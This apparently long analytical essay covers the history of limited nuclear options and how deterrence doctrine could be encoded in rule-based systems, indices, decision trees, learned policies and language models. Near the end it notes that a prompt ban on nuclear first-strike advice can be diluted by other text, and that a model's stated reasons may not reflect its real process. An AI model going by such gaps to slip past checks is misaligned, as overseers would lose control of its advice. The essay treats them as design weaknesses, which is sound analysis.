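The Kennedy administration wanted "flexible response", meaning a choice of military options in proportion to the attack. In 1962 McNamara proposed sparing Soviet cities as long as the Soviet Union spared American ones, and NATO adopted flexible response as its strategy in 1967. The war plan changed much less than the declared policy. In 1973 it had five attack options, and the smallest used 2,500 warheads, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*. Regional commanders had contingency plans for limited use, but no national policy defined the purpose of such use.

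Burr (2005), in *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People*, documents the Nixon administration's search for smaller nuclear options. According to the History News Network, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, feared being "paralyzed in a crisis" because he had no plan smaller than the full SIOP. Parts of the bureaucracy were unenthusiastic because they doubted that anyone could use a few nuclear weapons without setting off a much larger war.

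Nixon nevertheless signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242) in January 1974. A covering memo published by the Office of the Historian argued that it was no longer rational to aim to win a virtually unlimited exchange, since the Soviet Union could now destroy the United States even if the United States struck first. The doctrine of limited options therefore took MAD as its starting point. It aimed to end a war early, on acceptable terms and at the lowest feasible level of conflict, by clearly limiting each attack and holding other targets hostage. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, told Congress that the country needed options "other than suicide or surrender" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Schlesinger’s Limited Nuclear Options*, 2006).

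*The Lost Logic of Limited Nuclear Options* recounts that Schlesinger's guidance required planners to withhold attacks on the enemy's command and warning systems, because the enemy would need those systems to negotiate and end the war. The revised war plan took effect in January 1976, but Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, later pointed out that the government had never carried out some of what Nixon had ordered.

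Carter's Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59) replaced NSDM-242 in July 1980. The Office of the Historian's *Presidential Directive/NSC–59* called for pre-planned options with smaller sub-options, a secure reserve that could wait for a prolonged period, and staff able to build new plans at short notice from the latest intelligence. AI planning tools would mostly serve this last requirement. PD-59 also allowed the president to direct the first response mainly at "military and control targets", and listed command, control and communications among the targets. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier guidance, because an opponent who has lost contact with its own forces cannot order them to stop. Software that generates limited options should therefore treat the opponent's means of stopping the war as a protected category and flag any option that would damage it.

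Russia's *Basic Principles of State Policy on Nuclear Deterrence*, which President Vladimir Putin revised in November 2024, allow nuclear use in response to a conventional attack that critically threatens the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. The 2020 version required a conventional attack on Russia to threaten the very existence of the state. The revision also treats aggression by a non-nuclear state as a joint attack if a nuclear state supports it. *Pentagon drafts new nuclear strategy weighing tactical weapons against Russia, China* (Aris, 2026) calls the change a loosening. The doctrine's aim of halting escalation and ending a war on terms acceptable to Russia closely resembles the language of NSDM-242. Western analysts dispute whether this aim amounts to a plan to fire a few nuclear weapons early to make NATO back down.

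American policy is moving towards limited options again. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, told the Senate in March 2026 that no new Nuclear Posture Review was planned (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*). The Pentagon is instead conducting a less formal "nuclear strategy review", and the last full posture review was in 2022 (Arms Control Association, *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, 2026). The most recent official account of how the United States would use its nuclear weapons appears to be the Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024).

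Colby previewed the new review on 5 August 2026. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) quotes the call for "rationally employable, limited options" that could manage escalation without an "inexorable spiral". Liang infers that this means more types of tactical nuclear weapon, which have shorter ranges and smaller yields than strategic ones. Officials gave little indication whether the United States would use them first or only in response. On 24 November two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley, wrote to the defence secretary asking for the plans to be dropped, arguing that leaders may see lower-yield weapons as more "usable" (Wilkins, 2026, *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of “Tactical” Nuclear Weapons*).

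### Kahn's ladder

Every version of limited options assumes that the two sides can recognise a boundary and stop at it. Herman Kahn, a strategist who had worked at RAND, made the most elaborate attempt to list those boundaries. In *On Escalation* (1965), he arranged conflict on a ladder of 44 rungs, from "ostensible crisis" at the bottom to "spasm or insensate war" at the top, where both sides fire everything without calculation. Six thresholds divide the rungs into groups.

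| Threshold | Between rungs | What changes when a side crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| Don't rock the boat | 3 and 4 | A dispute becomes a crisis |
| Nuclear war is unthinkable | 9 and 10 | Leaders start to believe that nuclear war could happen |
| No nuclear use | 20 and 21 | Open use of nuclear weapons begins |
| Central sanctuary | 25 and 26 | Attacks reach the homelands of the main powers |
| Central war | 31 and 32 | The main powers enter general war |
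| City targeting | 38 and 39 | Cities become deliberate targets |

More than half the ladder lies above the threshold of nuclear use. Kahn wanted to show that leaders would still have choices there, and that an obvious line, such as the border of a homeland, could help both sides stop without negotiating. He treated the ladder as a metaphor and did not expect countries to climb it one rung at a time. The table's line between nuclear and non-nuclear war is also not exact, because Kahn placed "barely nuclear war", in which a weapon goes off by accident or in ambiguous circumstances, at rung 15, five rungs below the threshold.

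Two governments may also place the same attack on different rungs. *The Lost Logic of Limited Nuclear Options* proposes a sequence for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The United States would first strike the invasion fleet in the strait, then air bases belonging to China's Eastern Theater Command, and then nuclear-capable missiles of the Rocket Force. It would not strike intercontinental missile silos or the defence ministry. An American planner would see the whole sequence as a regional war, around rung 23. But the air bases are on the Chinese mainland, so China's leaders could reasonably conclude that the second step had crossed the central sanctuary threshold while the American homeland remained untouched. They could also see the attack on nuclear-capable missiles as the start of a disarming strike.

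Researchers still use escalation ladders of this kind to score how language models behave in simulated crises. One ladder is not enough for advising a government, so a reviewer should also ask where each option falls on the opponent's ladder and what evidence supports that placement.

### Whether leaders could keep control

In *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?* (1981), the Australian strategist Desmond Ball examined what would have to keep working for a nuclear war to stay limited. Leaders must know what the enemy has hit and be able to communicate with both their own forces and the other side. They would depend on radars, satellite ground stations and command posts, which are fewer than missile silos and much easier to destroy. A high-altitude nuclear explosion can also damage electronics over a very large area. Ball concluded that control would become very difficult to maintain once the two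 sides had used several tens of strategic weapons, and he doubted that the Soviet Union would observe limits that Americans had devised.

Robert Jervis's objection would apply even if every communication link survived. In *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984), Jervis argued that planners were treating nuclear weapons like very powerful conventional ones, as though the side with better options at each level of fighting would prevail. When each country can destroy the other, the side losing at one level can always raise the danger. The outcome then depends more on how much risk each government will accept than on how their weapons compare. This also weakens the stability-instability paradox somewhat, because an aggressor would feel safe fighting below the level of all-out nuclear war only if it were confident that the war would stay there.

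Supporters of limited options reply that the alternative is a threat nobody would carry out. Colby said that political leaders might simply refuse to use strategic options. The Heritage Foundation (2026) argues that theatre nuclear forces make a limited threat more credible, and so make adversaries more reluctant to start a war. The 2018 posture review claimed that flexible options "will raise the nuclear threshold", as CSIS's *Trump’s New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control* notes. Critics worry that such weapons would make commanders more favourable to nuclear use and blur the line between conventional and nuclear war. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) lists published arguments on both sides.

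PD-59 contained a partial answer to Ball, since it made the survival and repair of command systems as important to strategic stability as the size of the arsenals. Better communications would help, but by Ball's argument a war can stay limited only if the opponent's systems survive too, and the opponent must also want to stop. Supporters of limited options can also point out that if Russia or China fired a few weapons first, an American president with only large options would have to choose between doing nothing and making the war far worse.

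Supporters of limited options mostly claim that they prevent wars, while Ball and Jervis were mostly concerned with what happens once nuclear weapons are in use. Both could be right if such options made a first nuclear strike less likely but also made leaders too confident about controlling what followed. A program that recommends a limited strike in the middle of a war can't rely on the supporters' claim about prevention, because deterrence has already failed at least once. Its recommendation has to depend on what the opponent will do next, however many attacks the weapons prevented in peacetime.

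Wargames offer a little evidence about whether a limited nuclear exchange could stay limited. The best known is Proud Prophet, which the Pentagon ran in June 1983 with about two hundred participants, including senior officials and officers. In *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012), the strategist Paul Bracken, who took part, recalled that the Soviet team answered NATO's limited nuclear strikes with a massive attack. By his account, the initial exchanges killed half a billion people, and at least as many more would have died later from radiation and starvation. The Pentagon heavily redacted its own report on the game before releasing it, so outsiders cannot check how the escalation unfolded. Proud Prophet shows that experienced people trying to keep a war limited can fail, but a single game is not enough to estimate how often they would, and Americans played the Soviet side.

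### How much damage a limited attack would do

A nuclear attack is "limited" because of what the attacker holds back, but it can still kill a very large number of people. In September 1974 Schlesinger told a Senate subcommittee that a Soviet attack on all American missile silos might kill about 800,000 people. The senators asked Congress's Office of Technology Assessment to review the figure. Its panel of experts objected to several assumptions, including how well people would shelter from fallout and the height at which the warheads would explode. An explosion high in the air produces little local fallout, but one near the ground is better at destroying a hardened silo. When the Pentagon recalculated in 1975, its highest estimate was roughly 20 million deaths.

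The assumptions that kept the death toll low also made the attack less useful to the attacker. A Soviet planner who wanted to disarm the United States would have aimed more warheads at each silo and exploded some of them near the ground, which would have produced far more fallout. Anyone reviewing a damage estimate should therefore check that its figures for deaths and military effect come from the same simulated attack, because software makes it easy to take them from different runs.

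The Office of Technology Assessment's fuller 1979 study, *The Effects of Nuclear War*, estimated the immediate deaths from attacks of increasing size on the United States or the Soviet Union.

| Attack | Immediate deaths |
|---|---|
| One large city | 200,000 to 2 million |
| Oil refineries, with no more than ten missiles | 1 to 5 million |
| Nuclear forces, with or without bomber and submarine bases | 1 to 20 million |
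| A wide range of military and economic targets, with much of the arsenal | 20 to 160 million |

The study's highest estimate for an attack on nuclear forces equals its lowest for a full-scale attack. The estimates vary partly because of wind, weapon design and shelter, only some of which an attacker controls. According to the study, effects that nobody could calculate, such as economic collapse, were at least as important as the calculated ones. Its figures are based on the populations and arsenals of the 1970s, so a present-day system should not use them without adjustment.

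Smoke adds another uncertainty, because soot from burning cities could block sunlight and reduce harvests around the world. Xia and colleagues (*Nature Food*, 2022) modelled a war between India and Pakistan with 100 weapons of 15 kilotons each. They estimated 27 million direct deaths and about 255 million more people without enough food two years later. For a war between the United States and Russia, they estimated that more than five billion people could starve. An earlier Los Alamos study by Reisner and colleagues (2018) simulated the fires in a similar regional exchange and found that too little soot would reach the upper atmosphere to cause a nuclear winter.

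The US National Academies report *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) found large uncertainties, including in how much material would burn, how much soot the fires would produce and how high the soot would rise. If a program reports a single death toll for a limited exchange, that figure therefore depends on disputed scientific assumptions. If the higher estimates are right, a hundred small weapons could cause a global famine, and the harm from an exchange that stayed limited would be much closer to the harm from one that escalated.

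### How small the chance of escalation would have to be

The argument for limited use can be reduced to one inequality. Call the cost of conceding C, the cost of an exchange that stays limited L, and the cost of a full-scale exchange D. Let q be the probability that limited use ends in a full-scale exchange. The expected cost of limited use is then:

(1 − q)L + qD

Limited use is the lesser cost only if this is smaller than C. Rearranging gives a threshold for q:

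q < (C − L) / (D − L)

Suppose conceding means a loss of 10 units, an exchange that stays limited means a loss of 4, and a full-scale exchange means a loss of 1,000. The threshold probability of escalation is (10 − 4) / (1,000 − 4), or about 0.6 per cent. On these numbers, limited use makes sense only if at least 994 out of 1,000 such attempts would stay limited. The next table changes one loss at a time.

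| C | L | D | Highest acceptable q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1,000 | 0.60% |
| 10 | 0 | 1,000 | 1.00% |
| 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.10% |
| 50 | 4 | 1,000 | 4.6% |
| 10 | 4 | 10,000 | 0.06% |

If L is greater than C, no value of q can justify limited use. The damage estimates make this a serious possibility. Even with no chance of escalation, an attack that killed ten million people would be justified only if conceding were worse than ten million deaths.

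Even if a limited exchange did no harm, the threshold would rise only from 0.6 to 1 per cent. Using low-yield weapons to reduce the damage of a limited war therefore makes little difference to this calculation. To justify using them, their advocates must show that they also make escalation very unlikely.

The stakes have a larger effect. *The Logic of America's Defense Strategy* (Colby, 2026) argues that a war near an opponent's territory may matter more to the opponent than to Americans, and that American costs and risks should stay in proportion to American interests. In the formula, lower stakes mean a lower C, which reduces the risk of escalation a country can rationally accept. If the opponent would lose 50 units by conceding and the United States would lose 10, with their other losses equal, the opponent could rationally accept a risk of 4.6 per cent and the United States only 0.6 per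 cent. The opponent would then have reason to continue at levels of risk where an American president should stop.

Supporters can fairly object that conceding is also risky, because it may encourage another attack later. If conceding carries a 1 per cent chance of an eventual full-scale war, the highest acceptable q rises from 0.6 to about 1.6 per cent. This helps their case, but the decision now depends on the difference between two small probabilities, and nobody knows either of them. The formula also leaves out other choices, such as continuing to fight with conventional weapons, which may be better than both conceding and nuclear use.

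q has to measure the chance of full escalation over the whole war. If each round of limited strikes carried a 0.2 per cent chance of full escalation, the cumulative chance would be just below the 0.6 per cent threshold after three rounds and above it after four. A model that predicts only the opponent's next move will therefore understate q, unless the war is certain to end after that move.

Nobody can measure q, because no two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a limited nuclear exchange. The only wartime nuclear attacks, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, were against a country that had no nuclear weapons. To be 95 per cent confident that q was below 0.6 per cent, one would need about 500 comparable limited exchanges, all of which had stayed limited. Running a simulation 500 times would not provide this evidence, because how often the simulated opponent escalates depends on its designers'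 assumptions or its training data.

Experts can estimate q, and their disagreement would not always change the advice. Given the values in the first row, an expert who puts q at 1 per cent and one who puts it at 50 per cent should both reject limited use. To recommend it, they would have to be confident that q was below 0.6 per cent. The outcome of Proud Prophet and Ball's doubts about communications make such confidence very hard to defend, even though neither provides a numerical estimate.

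A machine that recommends limited nuclear use therefore relies on an assumed value of q. The value will be explicit in some programs, but in others it will be hidden in a scoring rule or a language model's training text. A reviewer should ask what the value is, who chose it and at what value the recommendation would change. If the vendor can supply only the losses assumed for each outcome, the reviewer can use them to infer a limit on q from the recommendation. With the losses in the first row, a recommendation to strike implies an assumed chance of full-scale war below 0.6 per cent.

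## Putting deterrence doctrine into a computer

Governments write nuclear doctrine for people, who can ask what it means or set it aside in an emergency. A computer can apply doctrine only after somebody has turned it into rules, numbers or text, and MAD takes a different form in each. It can be a ban on proposing a full-scale attack, a very large penalty that enough gains elsewhere could outweigh, or a default rule that stronger rules can override. In a language model, it is mostly a pattern in the training text, which contains many arguments for and against it.

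Steeb and Gillogly (1983), in *Design for an Advanced Red Agent for the Rand Strategy Assessment Center*, had to distinguish conditions that rule out an option from those that only count against it when they designed a simulated Soviet leadership. An earlier version compared the current situation with several hundred stored ones, added up the differences on about 15 features and showed an operator the four best matches. But no other advantage can make up for lacking an essential condition, such as enough warheads or permission to fly over a country. Steeb and Gillogly therefore proposed to apply yes-or-no tests first and score only the options that passed.

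Suppose a program scores plans from 0 to 10 on five features, one of which is whether the country would survive the enemy's reply. A plan that scores 9 on the other four and 0 on survival gets 36 points, one more than a plan that scores 7 on everything, so the program ranks the plan that destroys the country higher. Doubling the weight on survival would correct this example, but somebody would have to choose and defend that weight. A yes-or-no test for survival avoids the trade-off by rejecting any plan that fails it, whatever its other scores. But in a war between nuclear powers every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk of a full-scale exchange. A test that allowed no risk would reject every option, so the designers still have to decide how much risk to allow.

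One case makes the forms easier to compare. Two nuclear powers are fighting a conventional war when one of them detonates a low-yield nuclear weapon over the open ocean, killing no one. The other government asks its decision-support system what the explosion means and how to respond.

### Rules: RAND's Ivans and Sams

In 1978 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised both usual ways of studying nuclear strategy. War games with human teams were realistic but impossible to repeat exactly, and repeatable computer simulations left out human behaviour. *Automated War Gaming* (Shukiar, 1985) describes the system RAND built in response, which replaced the human teams with programs. A "Red Agent" made Soviet decisions, a "Blue Agent" made American ones, a third program decided for other countries, and a simulation calculated the results of combat. RAND intended the system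 for analysis and war games, where people could overrule it, and not for advising a president in a crisis.

*A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games* (Davis, Bankes and Kahan, 1986) describes the part of the war game that represented national leaders. Nobody knew how those leaders would behave in a nuclear war, so RAND wrote alternative versions of them, called "Ivans" for the Soviets and "Sams" for the Americans.

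The analyst began each version with a short essay on the leadership's world view and temperament, then added a checklist, sketches of how this leadership would expect a war to unfold, and a grid of the moves it might make up or down a 17-step escalation ladder. The analyst then wrote down a few guiding principles before starting on the rules. The published examples are Ivan K and Sam 5. Ivan K is strongly averse to nuclear war but believes that the Soviet Union could survive one and in some sense "prevail". Sam 5 sees nuclear weapons as a way to prevent war and would fire a few to show resolve. Ivan K therefore does not fully accept MAD, even if it correctly describes the two arsenals. A program has to represent what leaders believe as well as what the arsenals can do.

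The checklist records each leadership's policy on nuclear weapons, from "never use" to treating them like any other weapon. Each political attribute also has a priority. If defending an ally would require nuclear weapons but the leadership's nuclear policy forbids them, the attribute with the higher priority prevails. Even a "never use" policy can therefore be overridden, so a reviewer who finds one in a modern system should ask what ranks above it. In the 1986 prototypes, the checklist only guided the people writing the rules, and the programs did not yet use it directly.

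Once a game was running, the program for the national leadership worked through these steps:

1. It reduced detailed data, such as losses and the position of the front, to a few ratings. These covered the main theatre of war, events elsewhere, prospects and risks.
2. It adjusted its assumptions about the opponent, other countries and the way combat works.
3. It projected what would happen if the current plan continued.
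4. It set "escalation guidance", meaning whether to end the war, stay at the present level or go higher.
5. It chose objectives and then a strategy, which together picked out one of the war plans that analysts had stored in advance.
6. It set limits within the plan, such as which commanders could use nuclear weapons.
7. It tested the plan by simulating the next part of the war, and tried the next plan on a ranked list if the first one failed.

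The rules are close to ordinary English. One reads "If NATO-is-mobilizing Then Let Strategic-warning be Eur-gen-conv", which means that this Ivan treats NATO mobilisation as warning of a general conventional war in Europe. Larger decisions are in tables. Davis and colleagues print three lines of a simplified one for Sam 5, fighting a conventional war in Europe:

| Main theatre | Elsewhere | Prospects | Risks | Escalation guidance |
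|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals met | Good | Any | Any | End the war |
| Progress | Good | Good | Low | Continue the conventional war |
| No progress | Bad | Bad | Any | Demonstrative nuclear use in Europe |

The last line recommends nuclear use whatever the risks are. Under its guiding principles, however, Sam 5 must check whether the risks of escalation are acceptable before it escalates. The table is only an illustration, and the look-ahead test might have caught the problem later, but the great advantage of rules is that a reader can find an apparent contradiction like this in a minute.

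Another rule builds crisis instability into Ivan K by putting Schelling's logic of mutual fear into a few lines of code. When a tactical nuclear war is under way in Europe and there is warning of escalation, the program calculates how much worse the balance of intercontinental weapons would be if the Soviet Union fired second instead of first. If the difference is large enough, it rates the risks as "high". Ivan K's principles then allow it to escalate if it estimates that an American strike is probable and that firing second would be much worse.

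To look ahead, the program saved a copy of the whole game, ran the war forward against its own model of the opponent and then restored the original. Shukiar describes two such tests, one with the existing plan and one with the proposed plan. If no plan passed, the program stopped and reported that it had no suitable plan. This feature would be useful in any decision-support system.

The look-ahead had two limitations that matter for deterrence. The automatic projection recorded the state of the war after three days and after fourteen, so it could miss later escalation. The simulated opponent also could not run a look-ahead of its own, a restriction that prevented an endless loop of each side simulating the other. Davis and colleagues argued that deeper levels add little information, which is reasonable for troop movements. But deterrence depends on the opponent thinking ahead to retaliation,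 and a simulated opponent that cannot look ahead will account for retaliation only if someone has written that into its rules.

Programs of this kind usually copied the working rules of successful specialists, but Davis and colleagues admitted that in their field "there exist no real experts", because there had been very few superpower crises and no superpower wars. One reviewer of Ivan K called it "mealy-mouthed" and unlike any real Soviet leadership, while others found it very realistic. The team proposed to judge the models partly by whether they performed as well as experienced people running war games and by whether they considered the factors former policymakers thought important. A model could pass both tests by reproducing how Americans talk about nuclear war, even if it misrepresented how Soviet leaders would fight one.

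Ivan K has a rule for a case much like the explosion at sea. During a conventional war with the United States in Southwest Asia, one demonstrative nuclear explosion at sea makes the rating for events "elsewhere" bad, whatever else is happening. A general tactical nuclear war at sea produces the same rating, so this step does not distinguish one harmless explosion from dozens of sunk ships. If Sam 5 used the same rule, was making no progress in Europe and had bad prospects, the explosion would meet the remaining condition in the third line of its table, and the guidance would be to use a nuclear weapon in Europe. A reviewer could trace that path rule by rule. Davis and colleagues acknowledged that their ladder handled nuclear war at sea awkwardly and that leaders' attitudes to it might need separate treatment.

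### An index: the KGB's RYaN model

A program can also reduce doctrine to a single number and a danger level. In 1981 Soviet intelligence services began a collection programme, RYaN, to detect preparations for an American surprise attack (CIA, 1997). The KGB also ran a related computer model, which American documents call VRYAN. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a declassified review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, describes the model's purpose. It was meant to measure the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the overall balance of power, and to warn when Soviet strength had fallen so far that a pre-emptive attack might be justified.

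The model's database held "over 40,000 weighted elements", according to the review quoted in Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*. They covered military, economic and political factors that Soviet analysts considered decisive in the Second World War. The model rated Soviet power on a scale that fixed American power at 100. Its designers thought the Soviet Union was safe at 60 but preferred 70. By 1984 its rating had dropped to 45. Below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. No list of the weights is public.

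The index compared one country's power with another's, so it did not measure MAD, which depends on whether enough weapons would survive an attack to destroy the attacker. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union had over 7,000 strategic nuclear weapons. If one in fifteen had survived an attack and reached its target, more than 460 would have hit, above the 400 that McNamara thought sufficient against the Soviet Union. The index could therefore fall below 40 while MAD still held.

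The KGB had reason to worry about whether Soviet weapons would survive an attack. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, no Soviet bombers were ready for immediate take-off, only 15 to 18 per cent of the missile submarines were on patrol or in transit, and in most circumstances leaders might have had no more than ten minutes to decide on a response. A calculation of surviving weapons would have addressed those weaknesses directly, and including the strength of the economy only made the result harder to interpret.

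The explosion at sea would hardly have changed the index, and the leaders would have received no advice about it. If all 40,000 elements counted equally on a 100-point scale, each would be worth 0.0025 points. The designers would have had to give the explosion 2,000 times the average weight for it to move the index from 45 to 40. However, a few years of poor economic growth could have taken the index across the danger line even if nobody fired a weapon.

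The 40,000 weights are separate judgements, too many for a reviewer to check one by one. It would be more practical to change whole groups of weights, such as all the economic ones, and see whether the index still crossed the threshold.

The review describes the model as an attempt to measure the balance "objectively". According to the CIA study, the KGB already believed in the early 1980s that the balance was turning against the Soviet Union. Analysts who hold this view will tend to choose data and weights that confirm it, so the model's output restates their opinion as a precise-looking number. It is uncertain how far the figure drove Soviet decisions. The review found Soviet leaders "highly dependent on a computer model", but the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* notes that historians still disagree about how dangerous the period was.

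### A decision tree from Lawrence Livermore

A decision tree lays out choices and chance events in order, with a probability on each chance event and a value on each final outcome. Software works backwards from the outcomes to find the best choice at each point. *Decision Trees for Analysis of Strategies to Deter Limited Nuclear Use* (Edmunds, Garrett and Wuest, 2018) describes a tree built at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, in which "Red" considers seizing territory from an ally of "Blue" and both have nuclear weapons. The tree models Red's decisions and treats Blue's actions as chance events, with the probabilities that Red would assign to them.

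All the probabilities came from interviews with one deterrence expert, Jacek Durkalec. If Red mobilises, Blue mobilises fully 10 per cent of the time, partially 60 per cent of the time and not at all 30 per cent of the time. Against a fully mobilised Blue, Red's attack has a 30 per cent chance of success. If it succeeds, Blue uses a nuclear weapon 1 per cent of the time, sends more conventional forces 60 per cent of the time and gives in 39 per cent of the time.

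Red tries to minimise a weighted sum of four losses: military casualties, credibility at home, credibility abroad and the risk of nuclear escalation. To find the weights, the team asked Durkalec to stand in for Red's leaders and compare pairs of outcomes. Durkalec judged that running the risk of escalation was as bad as losing 30,000 troops, while the worst loss of credibility abroad was as bad as losing 20,000. A moderate loss of credibility at home equalled 12,500, which makes the worst such loss equal to 25,000. On a scale where 100,000 casualties count as 1, the four weights stand in the ratio 1 : 0.25 : 0.2 : 0.3. Dividing each by their total of 1.75 gives:

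loss = 0.571 × casualties/100,000 + 0.143 × home credibility + 0.114 × world credibility + 0.171 × escalation risk

This tree gives MAD a finite weight, equivalent to 30,000 casualties, which counts against Red firing a second nuclear weapon because doing so risks escalation. Losing all credibility at home counts as 25,000. If credibility abroad is left out, firing and stopping are therefore equal when stopping would lose Red all its credibility at home and cause 5,000 more casualties than firing. At 5,001, the software would advise Red to fire. If a full-scale exchange meant 100 million casualties, a weight of 30,000 would imply only a 0.03 per cent chance of one. Durkalec may have had nothing like that figure in mind, but a reviewer can calculate it from the weights and ask whether anybody believes it.

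Edmunds and colleagues call the weights the "most speculative parameters" in the model, so they varied three at a time and counted how often each choice came out best. With no weight on escalation risk, some combinations led Red to use a nuclear weapon after its attack had stalled, but none did when that weight was 0.25. Durkalec's weight of 0.171 lies between these two values.

Edmunds and colleagues also varied Blue's weapons and found that removing its low-yield submarine missile and its sea-launched cruise missile changed nothing. This result comes from the way the model describes weapons, which limits its use as an argument against them. Blue's weapons differ only in how likely Blue is to use them, how likely they are to get through, and whether their yield is high or low. Edmunds and colleagues admit that this leaves out whether a weapon is visible and so useful for signalling.

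An explosion over empty ocean is most likely a signal, so the published tree has no suitable branch for it. Sandia, another American nuclear weapons laboratory, used a scenario closer to this one. *Assessing Nuclear Escalation Possibilities using DYMATICA* (Bennett, Bernard and Naugle, 2016) describes a hypothetical adversary that responds to the arrival of an American carrier group with a high-altitude detonation.

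To advise the government facing the explosion at sea, designers would have to make that government the decision-maker in the tree and assign probabilities to the opponent's next moves. In the earlier calculation for limited nuclear use, the break-even chance of full escalation was about 1.6 per cent if conceding carried a 1 per cent chance of full-scale war. With the same losses, the tree would recommend a nuclear reply if its designers put the chance of full escalation at 1.5 per cent, and would advise against one at 1.7 per cent. A reviewer can see every number and find the point where the advice changes, but nobody could defend an estimate precise enough to show which side of that point is correct.

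### Learned policies and language models

In machine learning, a policy is a function that takes a situation and returns an action. One way to produce a policy is reinforcement learning, in which a program plays many simulated crises and shifts towards the choices that earned higher scores. The designers build their doctrine into the scoring and the simulator. They represent MAD as a heavy penalty for ending a simulated crisis in a full-scale nuclear exchange.

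A program that learns from simulated games can miss rare disasters. If limited nuclear use leads to a full-scale exchange once in 1,000 games, a program that tries it 500 times has a 61 per cent chance of never encountering the penalty, and may learn to treat limited use as safe. Over millions of games, it learns the simulator's rate of escalation accurately, but that rate is still the designers' guess. A program trained to imitate human war-game players picks up their habits, including the overconfidence about cyberattacks that Schneider and colleagues observed.

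To learn how to respond to the explosion at sea, a policy must be trained in a simulator where such explosions happen and opponents react to them. The trained policy returns an action, or a score for each possible action. A reviewer can read the scoring formula and test the policy on as many cases as time allows, but has no table of rules to read, because the policy consists of a very large number of numerical settings with no individual meaning.

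A language model already contains views on deterrence because its training text includes writing by strategists and their critics, official statements, and novels about nuclear war. Developers can add doctrine in three main ways: by training the model further on selected examples, by writing instructions in the prompt (the text the model receives with each question), or by using retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt.

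A rule in a conventional program, such as RAND's, excludes an option every time its condition is true. A similar-looking instruction in a prompt, such as "never recommend a nuclear first strike", only makes some answers much less likely, and other text in the same prompt can weaken its effect. Designers who want a real prohibition have to put it in a separate program that checks the model's proposals. That program can reliably block a numbered option from a fixed list, but it may miss a paragraph that recommends "a proportionate demonstration of resolve" without specifying the action.

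Retrieval has a different weakness because official documents disagree. The American guidance of the 1970s protected the enemy's command system, while PD-59 listed it among the targets. A model that received a passage from only one of these documents could give the opposite advice to what it would give with the other, and cite genuine doctrine in both cases. The search software often chooses between such passages by how closely their wording matches the question.

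The model would need a written description of the explosion at sea, and whoever wrote it would have to interpret the event. "Warning shot", "nuclear attack on the fleet's operating area" and "unexplained detonation" could all describe the same event in the first hour. The model would probably produce a fluent memo with several options, and a second run might produce a different memo. A reviewer could inspect the prompt, the retrieved passages and a large sample of answers. The model could also generate reasons for its recommendation, but these may not match the process that produced it. RAND's system, by contrast, could list the rules it had applied.

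The table compares how each form would handle the explosion.

| Form | What it needs | What it returns | What a reviewer can inspect | Where MAD sits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | A place on the ladder for the explosion, and ratings for the rest of the war | A level of escalation and a war plan | Every rule and the path through them | Rules of thumb and ranked prohibitions |
| Index | A weight for the explosion | A nearly unchanged number | The weights and danger level, if available | Nowhere |
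| Decision tree | All options, probabilities and losses | The option with the lowest expected loss | Every number, and where the advice changes | A large but finite cost |
| Learned policy | A simulator and a scoring formula | An action, or scores for several | The simulator, the formula and test results | A penalty in the score |
| Language model | A description in words, instructions and documents | A written assessment that may vary | The prompt, the documents and repeated answers | A pattern in text, perhaps with a written ban |

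These forms can be combined. A language model could summarise reports, a tree could compare the options and fixed rules could remove forbidden ones. Such a system would be easier to inspect than a language model alone, provided that nothing could override the rules. But the tree and the rules would still rely on the language model's summary for their facts, and could not correct it if it was misleading.

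### Doctrine that is vague on purpose

Governments often leave nuclear doctrine vague so that an opponent cannot calculate how far it can safely go. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) quotes the American posture of 2018, which kept the option of launching some forces promptly and noted that the United States had "never adopted a 'no first use' policy". Keeping that option open does not establish when a president would use it. Edmunds and colleagues had to put a number on similar uncertainty, and chose 1 per cent for one point in their war scenario. Russia's doctrine of 2024 refers to a conventional attack that "critically" threatens sovereignty or territorial integrity. To turn that into a rule, a programmer has to decide whether losing one town, province or air base would count.

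A language model can repeat the vague phrase without defining it, but it has to interpret the phrase when somebody asks whether a particular attack qualifies, and its answer may differ the next day. It is safer to write down several readings, run the analysis with each and tell the user whether the advice changes. A single precise reading also creates a security problem, because an opponent who stole the program would learn, or think it had learned, the threshold the government had deliberately concealed.

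### Guessing the opponent's doctrine

The opponent's doctrine is even harder to encode, because the real version is secret and the opponent's leaders may not follow it. RAND gave Ivan K six possible American opponents, including Blue 1, which is slow and might even surrender to avoid a large war, and Blue 6, which is willing to strike first at almost any level. In a sample rule, Ivan K starts to assume it faces Blue 6 as soon as it detects warning of escalation beyond nuclear war in Europe. This is a form of learning, but it is limited to the six descriptions that RAND's analysts had thought of. Shukiar warned that a program could overreact and choose an opponent more extreme than the real one. Two governments with programs like this could each prepare for the worst version of the other, and each would see the other's preparations as evidence that its assumption was right.

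Human analysts also make the opposite mistake. In 1984 two American intelligence estimates stated confidently that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict with the United States. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board later concluded that the evidence had not justified such certainty and that the Soviet fear of war was probably real. It recommended that analysts keep several explanations open and rate each one on how likely it is and how dangerous it would be to reject it wrongly.

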